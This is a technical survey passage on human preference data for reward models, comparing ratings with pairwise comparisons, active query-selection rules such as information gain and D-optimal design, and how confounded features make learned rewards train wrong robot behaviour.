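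The "rating" here was also much more careful than picking a number from 1 to 5. Comparison probably helps most when the alternative is to give a number without following a set procedure, as with the crowdworkers' distance estimates.

### Reward models trained on both kinds of label

Developers care about labels mainly for the reward model they produce. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against ratings in control tasks, but with simulated labellers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on both kinds of label from people, using the same prompts and language model responses.

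Three to five annotators worked on each pair of responses. Each annotator first rated both responses on a five-point scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The annotator then chose the preferred response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

The researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and averaged them. They dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and pairs whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training.

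For ratings, they trained the reward model to predict the score directly. For comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry loss, with two ways of including the strength of preference $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\text{margin: } -\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m) \qquad\quad \text{weight: } -m\,\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

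Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, and the annotator said "much better". The ordinary loss is 0.31. With the margin it is 2.13, because the chosen response has to be 3 points ahead to bring the loss down to 0.69. With the weight it is 0.94, as if three people had given the same answer.

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model gives the better response a higher reward, averaged over four categories.

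| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, choice only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7 |
| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons scored almost the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Training only on which response was preferred, without how strongly, tied for last place. It fell behind mostly on safety and on telling great responses from good ones, but did better than training on ratings in mathematics and code.

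Training on ratings alone scored 93.0, and further training on comparisons raised the score to 93.7. With the plain or margin loss, this second stage did not improve on ratings alone. The last step in the table adds no labels, but multiplies the change in the network's weights from the ratings-only model to the combined one by about 1.5.

This test does not hold human effort equal. Each pair took one comparison but at least two ratings, so comparisons achieved nearly the same score with at most half as many labels. However, the annotators had already examined both responses for five qualities before comparing them, which probably made their comparisons better than quick choices would have been.

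The labels show why the two formats complement each other. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, so they mostly measured the same thing. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. This may be why ratings converted into comparisons trained relatively poor Bradley–Terry models in the researchers' early experiments. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) proposes checking for such mismatches by converting each pair of ratings into "first better", "second better" or "equal" and counting how often this matches the direct choice.

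A reward model trained on ratings can also show that both responses are bad, because it learns the scores themselves and not just the gaps between them, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the reward model trained on ratings gave scores that typically fell between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best combined model, whose last stage of training used comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 with no fixed meaning. A developer can use the first model to discard every response below some standard, but can use the second only to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

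The order of presentation could bias either format. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their helpfulness ratings showed a similar imbalance, favoring the second response in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This may not be a bias, since the second response may have come from a stronger language model more often.

### A language model that was bad at both

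*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for comparisons, finding that ranking responses by score was 4.5 times noisier than comparing them directly. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct. Human experts supplied only the reference ratings, from 1 to 5, for 1,086 pieces of creative writing.

For each extra point that the experts gave a text, the model's average score rose by just 0.028 points, and its scores scattered around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.707. To express the scatter in the experts' units, the researchers divided it by 0.028. They also multiplied it by the square root of 2, because ranking two texts uses two scores:

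$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.707}{0.028}\approx 35.7$$

The estimated noise is 7.85 for direct comparisons of texts one point apart. The unrounded estimate for scores is 35.65, about 4.5 times as large.

Both noise levels are very large for a scale only four points wide. Under Thurstone's model, a judge with a noise of 7.85 picks the better of two texts one point apart 55% of the time, and a judge with a noise of 35.65 picks it 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for scores is also very uncertain, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The experts' ratings explained only 0.3% of the variation in the model's scores, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with 1,086 texts, so the true noise could be half as large or infinite.

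The model's comparisons were not much more accurate when the choice should have been easy. When one text was rated 1 and the other 5, the model was right 56% of the time, which implies a noise of 25.5, though there were only 53 such pairs. Using that figure, the advantage of comparisons over scores shrinks from 4.5 times to 1.4 times. The human experts, by contrast, agreed with one another 81.5% of the time when they rated the texts. The result is evidence that this language model couldn't score creative writing and could compare it only slightly better, but not that people have the same difficulty with scores.

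Zhao and colleagues also claim, based on general learning theory, that comparisons need far fewer labels than ratings as the required precision rises. This can't hold for every way of generating labels, because both formats improve at the same rate in the models that Shah and colleagues analysed.

A model's comparisons may also be a poor guide to people's. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a language model's choices with those of human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. The model's choices matched the reviewers' 63% of the time on which text followed its instructions better, but only 40% of the time on which was better written. The model's choices on quality were quite consistent, staying the same 83% of the time when the two texts were swapped, even though they often differed from the reviewers'.

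### Superficial differences

Placing two responses side by side draws attention to their differences. If the responses are equally good, those differences may be trivial, such as a more confident tone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects four open language models acting as judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*.

One experiment used answers to 80 varied questions and recorded which answer in each pair the judges preferred. Another language model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. When the judges compared the answers again, they switched to the rewritten one about 35% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order flipped only about 9% of the time. The three kinds of rewriting had almost identical effects.

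For open questions like these, a switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people would find the politer answer better. For a second experiment, which had right answers, the researchers wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as "use exactly three paragraphs". The correct verdict was a tie when both responses obeyed all three. When judges scored the responses separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, depending on the judge. Judges who compared the responses directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though their prompt offered that option.

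The same experiment suggests that scores are fine enough to register real differences in quality, so coarseness alone does not explain why they resist superficial changes. When one response broke some of the instructions, both formats usually identified the better response. When the researchers then made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for tasks such as following instructions or factual correctness, where each response can be checked on its own. They advise against forced choices when people have only weak preferences.

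They also found that models' comparisons are sometimes circular. For one dataset, when a small Llama model preferred $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, it failed to prefer $A$ to $C$ in 10.8% of cases, and a larger one failed in 7.6%. Separate scores can't be circular because numbers always have an order.

All of these judges were language models. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. They may have noticed real differences that were too small for a five-point scale, or they may have shared a bias toward a certain style. Testing which explanation is right would require people to both compare and rate responses that differ only in style.

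### Ties and strength of preference

Many of the weaknesses of a plain choice come from allowing only two answers, but designers of labelling tasks disagree about which answers to add. Wang and colleagues left out ties so that annotators would look harder for differences. Annotators still disagreed, and 22% of the pairs ended up with an average preference of zero. The researchers excluded these pairs from training, after several people had spent time on each one.

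*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) allowed ties, and many of the disagreements in its data were about when to call a tie. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs, and a language model judged the same pairs. Over all pairs, agreement between the person and the model was 0.63 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time.

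People also contradict their own earlier judgments, possibly more often when their preference is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between chatbot responses on a five-point scale that included "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% for responses they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". This difference could be chance in a sample this small, but it is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If it is real, it would justify giving strong preferences more weight in training, as the most successful loss in HelpSteer2-Preference did.

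Extra questions add little time when annotators spend most of their time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed annotators on pairs of long responses to difficult questions. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and described what was wrong, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. A developer who asks only for a choice between long responses therefore gets at most one bit of information from about seven minutes of reading. For two-second video clips, where the whole judgement takes a few seconds, even one extra question could double the time per label.

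## How to calculate which pair to ask about next

Labeling a pair can take minutes of reading, so it is worth calculating which pair to ask about. Active selection scores many candidate pairs before showing one to a person.

The software keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. It predicts how a person with each of those reward functions would judge each candidate pair, and uses these predictions to score the pairs. A person then judges the pair with the highest score. The methods below differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

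Suppose only two equally likely reward functions are left. Under the first, the person mainly wants a robot to be fast, and under the second, they mainly want it to keep away from bystanders. One candidate pair shows a fast robot passing close to a bystander and a slow robot keeping its distance. A person with the first reward function would choose the fast robot 90% of the time, and a person with the second would choose it 10% of the time. Another candidate pair shows two robots moving almost identically, and a person with either reward function would choose each robot 50% of the time.

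Averaged over the two rewards, the forecast is 50% for both pairs, so a rule that picks the pair with the least predictable answer rates them equally. But only the answer to the first pair is good evidence about what the person wants, because the answer to the second is random under either reward.

### Disagreement between reward models

A simple score for neural networks uses an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same task, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Each network trains on a different random sample of the answers, so the networks' predictions tend to be similar for behaviours like those people have judged, and to differ for others. For each candidate pair, every network predicts the chance that a person would choose $A$. The score is the variance of these predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

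If the two rewards in the example were two networks, they would predict 0.9 and 0.1 for the first pair. Each prediction is 0.4 from the mean, so the variance is 0.16. For the second pair, both would predict 0.5, so the variance is 0. Choosing the pair with the higher variance therefore correctly selects the first pair. This method can fail when the networks make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree and the variance is low even though a label would help.

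### Volume removal

With only a few features, the software can keep a probability distribution over all possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance of that answer under those weights. The total is then below 1, so the software rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Volume removal scores a pair by how far the total is expected to fall before the rescaling.

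Let $\bar p$ be the chance of answer $A$, averaged over the belief. Answer $A$ leaves a total of $\bar p$, so it removes $1-\bar p$, and answer $B$ removes $\bar p$. Weighting each by its chance gives

$$\text{volume removed} = \bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

The highest possible score is 0.5, when $\bar p$ is 50%. This rule would work very well if people never made mistakes, because each answer would rule out every setting that had predicted the opposite, and the best question would eliminate half of the possibilities whichever answer came back.

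Real answers are noisy, and with noisy answers the rule can give its highest score to a pair whose answer provides no information. If the two behaviours are identical, every setting of the weights predicts a 50% chance of $A$. Either answer then halves every probability, so the total falls by half, which is the highest score. Rescaling doubles every probability and returns the belief to what it was before the question.

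*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the same behaviour twice always gets the best possible score under volume removal. The paper argues that the method worked in practice only because the search for the best pair is imperfect. The score has many local peaks, and the search usually stops at one where the two behaviours differ.

Even then, the question may be too hard to answer. In their example, a household robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal chooses the question that divides this range in half, which is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An accurate answer would be very useful, but people can't see the difference between those speeds.

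### Information gain

Information gain compares the belief before the answer with the belief after the rescaling, so an answer that changes nothing scores zero. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$\text{information gain} = h(\bar p) - \text{average of } h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of answer $A$ under one particular reward, and $h$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when the reward is unknown. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, because people don't always answer the same way.

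For the first pair in the example, the forecast is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either reward the answer splits 90/10, so the second term is 0.47 bits, and the information gain is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. For the second pair, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The table includes some other pairs.

| Chance of choosing $A$ under each reward | Average | Variance | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
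|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 75% and 25% | 50% | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 99% and 50% | 74.5% | 0.060 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first four pairs the same score. Information gain rates the 90/10 pair about 18 times as high as the 60/40 pair, because a person with either reward could answer it more confidently. Questions that are easy to answer therefore tend to score well without a separate term for ease. The last pair is the easiest to answer, but it doesn't score well because everyone would answer it the same way.

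Variance and information gain usually agree, but variance ranks the 75/25 pair above the 99/50 pair, and information gain ranks them the other way. Information gain is roughly proportional to the variance divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so for the same variance it is higher when the average forecast $\bar p$ is far from 50%. If an answer is almost impossible under one reward, seeing that answer nearly rules the reward out.

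### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the methods using simulated labellers. The tasks were a simple mathematical system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and generated 500,000 candidate pairs. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true weights in direction.

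The reward model learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated labellers also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions chosen by information gain, especially early on, when a wrong answer can distort the choice of later questions. Their error rate on these questions was only slightly lower than on random pairs. The comparison favoured information gain in one respect, because the simulated labellers made mistakes at exactly the rates that the calculation assumed.

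Adding an "about equal" answer helped both methods. Volume removal improved partly because two identical behaviours no longer get the best score, but information gain was still faster. The extra answer also reduced mistakes, and on three of the four tasks the ties gave useful information about the weights. The extended model requires a threshold for the smallest difference a person can notice. When that threshold varied between simulated people and the software had to learn it, allowing ties still worked better than forcing a choice.

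The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant ranked the features by importance, which was meant to make their answers more consistent, and then answered 30 questions. Half came from each method, in random order, and participants didn't know which method had produced each question.

On all three tasks, participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer than the volume-removal ones ($p<0.005$). Volume removal produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart. Information gain avoided this problem, and the difference was significant on the driving and tossing tasks. For those two tasks, participants also watched one behaviour optimised for each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain.

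This is good evidence that the change of rule helps people, not just simulated labellers. The user study had no random condition, so it doesn't show that a robot would learn its reward from people faster with information gain than with random pairs.

### Looking only one question ahead

All these rules are greedy, meaning they choose the best next question without planning later ones. Finding the best whole sequence is generally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues claimed in 2019 that greedy information gain comes close to the best sequence, but *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states that it has no such guarantee. The 2019 argument relied on diminishing returns, where a question becomes less valuable as other answers come in. This holds on average for a list of questions fixed in advance, but a particular answer can make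 another question more valuable.

Suppose the first reward now has a 90% probability. Asking about the 90/10 pair is then expected to give only 0.21 bits of information, because the answer is fairly predictable. If the person gives the less likely answer, the two rewards become equally likely again, and asking about the same pair a second time is expected to give 0.53 bits.

The same example shows a gap in their stopping rule. The rule gives each question a penalty in bits and stops when no question is expected to yield more information than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.22 bits it would stop immediately, since the best question yields only 0.21. But asking one question, then a second only if the first answer is surprising (which happens 18% of the time), would yield an average of 0.31 bits for an average penalty of 0.26. The published proof doesn't cover this plan because it assumes a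 fixed number of further questions. The rule is still a reasonable approximation, and in simulations it stopped close to the best point. The penalty can also vary by question. In one version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, it is lower for a pair whose behaviours differ much more in one feature than in any other.

### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Information gain requires predictions from many possible rewards. Fisher information uses only the current best estimate. It measures how precisely an answer would determine the weights if that estimate were about right. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the formula for the Bradley–Terry model. With a single weight, and a pair whose behaviours differ by $x$ in the feature,

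$$\text{Fisher information} = p\,(1-p)\,x^2$$

The information from separate answers adds up, and the squared error of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the total information. A pair that people answer 50/50 has $p(1-p)=0.25$. A pair that they answer 99/1 has $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, about 25 times less. If both pairs have the same feature difference, about 25 answers to the 99/1 pair give as much information as one answer to the 50/50 pair.

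A pair that splits people evenly isn't always the best one to ask about. Two identical behaviours split people evenly, but $x$ is zero, so the Fisher information is zero too. With only one feature, a larger difference between the behaviours increases $x^2$ but makes the answer more predictable, which reduces $p(1-p)$. The product of the two is highest when the reward gap is about 2.4, where people choose the better behaviour 92% of the time.

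When the reward depends on several features, two behaviours can be very different and still have equal rewards. For example, a person might give clearance from bystanders a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 1. If one behaviour makes 4 metres more progress than the other but has 2 metres less clearance, the reward gap is zero. This is a trade-off query, in which each behaviour is better on one feature, and the answer provides a lot of information about the ratio of the weights.

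When there are several weights, the uncertainty about them forms an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where the weights are poorly known. D-optimal design chooses the pair that shrinks the volume of this ellipsoid the most. The score is

$$\ln\!\left(1+p(1-p)\,s^2\right), \qquad s^2 = x^{\top}\Sigma\,x$$

where $x$ is now the list of feature differences, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors are related. Together they give $s^2$, the current variance of the estimated reward gap. Other versions minimise the average variance of the weights (A-optimal) or improve the least certain direction (E-optimal).

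Suppose two weights each have a best estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. A pair that differs by 3 in the first feature has $s^2=9$ and a score of $\ln(1+0.25\times9)=1.18$. One answer reduces the variance of the first weight to about 0.31. If the forecast stays near 50%, the same pair would then score only 0.53, while a pair that differs by 3 in the second feature would still score 1.18. Under D-optimal design, the next question would therefore use the pair that differs in the second feature.

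The formula can also be applied to the two pairs from the start of the section. A 90/10 split corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, so the gap in the first pair is either 2.2 or −2.2, and $s^2$ is 4.8. Half the D-optimal score, converted to bits, is 0.57, close to the exact information gain of 0.53. In the second pair the gap is zero under both rewards, so $s^2$ and the score are zero. The approximation is less accurate when the gap is very uncertain. With a standard deviation of 4, the same calculation gives 1.16 bits, but the answer to a two-way choice can provide at most 1 bit.

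For a neural network, the Stanford course replaces each feature with a gradient, the rate at which the behaviour's score changes as one of the network's weights changes. Networks have too many weights for it to be practical to use all the gradients, so for language models the course uses only the inputs to the last layer.

### Choosing several pairs at once

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that people in an early robotics study complained about the wait for each new question. Choosing one pair at a time also prevents several people from answering at once, since each question depends on the previous answer. Choosing a batch of pairs together solves both problems, but it needs some extra labels because the earlier answers in a batch can't inform the choice of later pairs.

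Taking the ten pairs with the highest scores works badly because similar pairs have similar scores, so the batch may contain the same question ten times. The scores for ten copies of the 90/10 pair add up to 5.3 bits, but with only two possible rewards there is only one bit to learn. The second copy adds just 0.21 bits to the first.

Checking every possible batch is infeasible, since there are about $2.25\times10^{16}$ ways to choose ten pairs from even the 200 most informative. Biyik and colleagues therefore tried several shortcuts. One groups the 200 pairs into ten clusters with similar feature differences and takes the most central pair from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative one until ten are left.

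Their preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes sets of similar items unlikely. In its simplest form, it scores a batch of two questions as

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-S^2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the information gains of the two questions and $S$ is their similarity, from near 0 for very different questions to 1 for identical ones. If two questions have a similarity of 0.99, the last factor is 0.02. If their similarity is 0.1, it is 0.99. Two different questions therefore score about 50 times as high as two near-copies with the same information gains. For larger batches the software adds one question at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. Biyik and colleagues report that this method learned best in their simulated robot tasks.

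D-optimal design can also build varied batches of questions. How much the ellipsoid shrinks depends on the forecast but not on the actual answer, so the software can update the ellipsoid for the first question before anyone answers it, and then choose the second.

### Optimism can lead to the wrong comparisons

A system that keeps training draws its candidate pairs from its own behaviours, so choosing what to try also means choosing what to ask. In one common approach, optimistic exploration, the system acts as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow, tries them, and learns from the result. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows why this can go wrong when the feedback consists of comparisons.

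Their first example has one good response, with a reward of 1, and two poor ones, with rewards of 0. The system begins by choosing among them at random. An existing method called VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed baseline, which in the simplest case is the good response. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, there is no evidence of how the poor ones compare with it, and VPO optimistically estimates that their rewards are far higher. The system then produces the two poor responses almost every time, and people compare them with each other. More of these answers can't correct the mistake, because they don't connect the good response to the others in the comparison graph.

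Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the system stays well below the best achievable result for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the method allows and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $r_{\max}=1$, that is about 11,000 rounds when $\beta=0.1$ and more than $10^{21}$ when $\beta=0.02$, which they cite as a typical value for InstructGPT.

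Two other methods compare each new response with one from the starting model, but this helps little if the starting model nearly always gives a terrible response. Suppose its usual response has a reward of 0 and two better responses have rewards of 7 and 5. Each of the better ones beats the terrible one more than 99% of the time, so the answers hardly help to distinguish them. If the two were compared directly, the one with a reward of 7 would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that comparing with the starting model can also leave a method stuck for an exponentially long time, although they guarantee only that the chance of this is at least 1 in 64.

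Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current version of the system with one from the previous version, so that the baseline improves as the system does. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, multiplied by factors that don't grow exponentially with $r_{\max}/\beta$. For $\beta=0.02$, the exponent is about 0.505. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and a starting model that doesn't prefer bad responses too strongly. They report no experiments, so the size of the problem in real language models is unknown.

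### Concentrating on undecided pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, have a different goal. They start with a fixed collection of response pairs and want a reward model that picks the right winner in every one. D-optimal design keeps reducing uncertainty about a reward gap even after its sign is clear. Their greedy method instead scores each pair as

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated reward gap}|$$

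Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first gap is more uncertain, but it is almost certainly positive, so it scores −1. The second could have either sign and scores 0.3, so the method selects the second pair.

The greedy method can save many labels. In one example, each of $d$ pairs depends on its own weight, and every gap is 1 except for one small gap $\epsilon$. A method that only reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps querying every pair until it resolves the hardest one. The greedy method needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

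Zhao and Jun also give a second, more elaborate algorithm with a general guarantee. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case and were the same for easy and hard collections. Theirs depends on the particular collection, through the quantity

$$\rho^* = \min_{\text{allocations}}\;\max_{\text{pairs}}\;\frac{\text{variance of the estimated gap}}{(\text{true gap})^2}$$

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs, and the variance is what this division would give per unit of labelling. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to $\rho^*$, up to logarithmic factors. When reward gaps are bounded, no method that works on every collection can improve on this term by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

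The guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right, that the reward is linear in known features, and that no pair is an exact tie. The algorithm must also be given, in advance, how close to certain the answer is for the most predictable pair. The proof requires a final set of labels that didn't influence which questions were asked, so the algorithm ends by asking all the questions from its main rounds again, which few developers would want to pay for.

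The researchers tested the simpler greedy method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset of real human preferences. They trained only a linear reward on features from a frozen language model, adding labels in batches of 50. Across 50 random splits of the data, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and nearly caught up.

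They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models scored the choices, and the greedy method did better on average, but its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the differences could have been due to chance. People supplied the labels but did not judge the final responses. Larger tests of selection rules on language models have had mixed results.

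The goal of getting every pair right also gives a lot of weight to near ties. These need the most labels, but mistakes about them usually matter least because the two responses are almost equally good. If the goal is to train a better language model, it may make more sense to leave some near ties undecided.

### When the calculation is wrong

Each score relies on a model of how people make mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as this model. Suppose the software assumes people answer the first example pair 90/10, but they are tired and answer 70/30. The answer is then worth 0.12 bits instead of 0.53, and the software updates too strongly on it. After three answers in favour of the fast robot, it would put the probability of the first reward at 99.9%, when the correct figure is 93%, and would stop asking about speed and clearance too soon.

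A similar problem arises if people care about a feature that the reward model can't represent, such as noise. None of these rules will select pairs for their difference in noise, and the software will treat choices based on noise as random errors. A related problem arises when the model includes a feature that the person has neglected. Some researchers address this by changing the starting belief.

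Deep networks add another source of error. The gradient version of D-optimal design assumes that the network's scores change linearly with its weights, which is accurate only for small changes. Training on a new batch of labels may change the network enough to make the old gradients misleading. Zhao and Jun avoided this problem by freezing the network that supplied the features, so their results don't show how well the method works when the whole network is trained.

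Even a correct calculation can select questions whose answers don't improve the trained system. Suppose the two remaining rewards for a self-driving car differ only in which of two crashes they score lower. Comparing the crashes could provide 0.53 bits, the same as the pair about speed and clearance. But a car trained on either reward would avoid both crashes and drive the same way, so the label wouldn't improve its driving. Information gain and D-optimal design count uncertainty about the reward whether or not it affects what the trained system does. Most of the simulations of robot tasks have a similar limitation, because they measure the accuracy of the learned reward rather than the robot's behavior. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

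## Queries that isolate one feature of a behaviour

A selection rule can only choose from the available pairs. Suppose that in every clip, slow robots keep well away from bystanders and fast robots pass close to them. If people consistently choose the slow, distant robots, they may care about speed, distance or both. More comparisons of these clips can't show which, because the two features are confounded, meaning that they vary together across the pairs shown.

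### Two features that always move together

Let $w_1$ be the weight on slowness and $w_2$ the weight on clearance. In every pair, the slower robot is ahead by the same amount $\delta$ on both features, so the reward gap is

$$w_1\delta + w_2\delta = (w_1+w_2)\,\delta$$

The answers depend only on the sum of the weights. In the table, four rewards have weights that add up to 1, and $\delta$ is also 1.

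| Weight on slowness | Weight on clearance | Chance of choosing slow and distant over fast and close | Chance of choosing slow and close over fast and distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

All four fit the labels equally well, including the last, which treats clearance as bad. A penalty on large weights would favour the even split, because 0.5 and 0.5 have the smallest sum of squares, but that preference comes from the penalty, not from people. Testing the reward model on new pairs from the same stock wouldn't expose the problem, because they contain the same coincidence. The problem appears only when the trained robot does something that separates the features, such as creeping past a bystander at arm's length.

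Two real features are rarely perfectly correlated. If their correlation across the pairs is $\rho$, and the answers are near 50/50, then estimating one weight to a given precision takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many labels as with uncorrelated features. This is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99. The sum of the weights remains easy to learn, so a reward model can predict answers accurately long before it has the individual weights right.

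### Accurate reward models that train bad behaviour

Neural networks have the same difficulty. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. A simulated labeller answered every query correctly according to a known true reward. They then trained one system on the learned reward and another on the true one.

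In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
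| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. The learned reward scored this behaviour at 45.0 on average, and the arm trained on the true reward at only 3.4, so the training had worked and the error was in the learned reward. Among the behaviours used for comparisons, those with faster joints tended to have slightly higher true reward, and the reward model had learned a small positive weight on joint speed. The trained arm spun far faster than anything in those comparisons, so a small error in the weight became a large error in the score.

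In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every recorded behaviour, so its distance to the mouth and its signed position in front of the mouth fell together. The reward model learned to give higher scores to lower signed positions, and the signed position keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The model therefore gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head.

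Tien and colleagues found that distractor features can make the problem worse. These are inputs to the reward model that don't affect the true reward, such as the joint angles in Reacher. The more of these they removed, the better the arm performed. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

Performance also fell sharply when the simulated labeller gave noisy answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always being right, even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. In one set of runs, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet adding more of these noisy labels made the results worse.

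Hiding a relevant feature was the most harmful change. In Feeding, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when its reward model had information about what happened to the food. Without this information, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward, also without this information, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the task could be learned without it and the problem was in learning the reward.

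Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in Reacher only from 4.0% to 10.0%. The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the system's own behaviours. The researchers tried 50 rounds of this and the reward was still wrong, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

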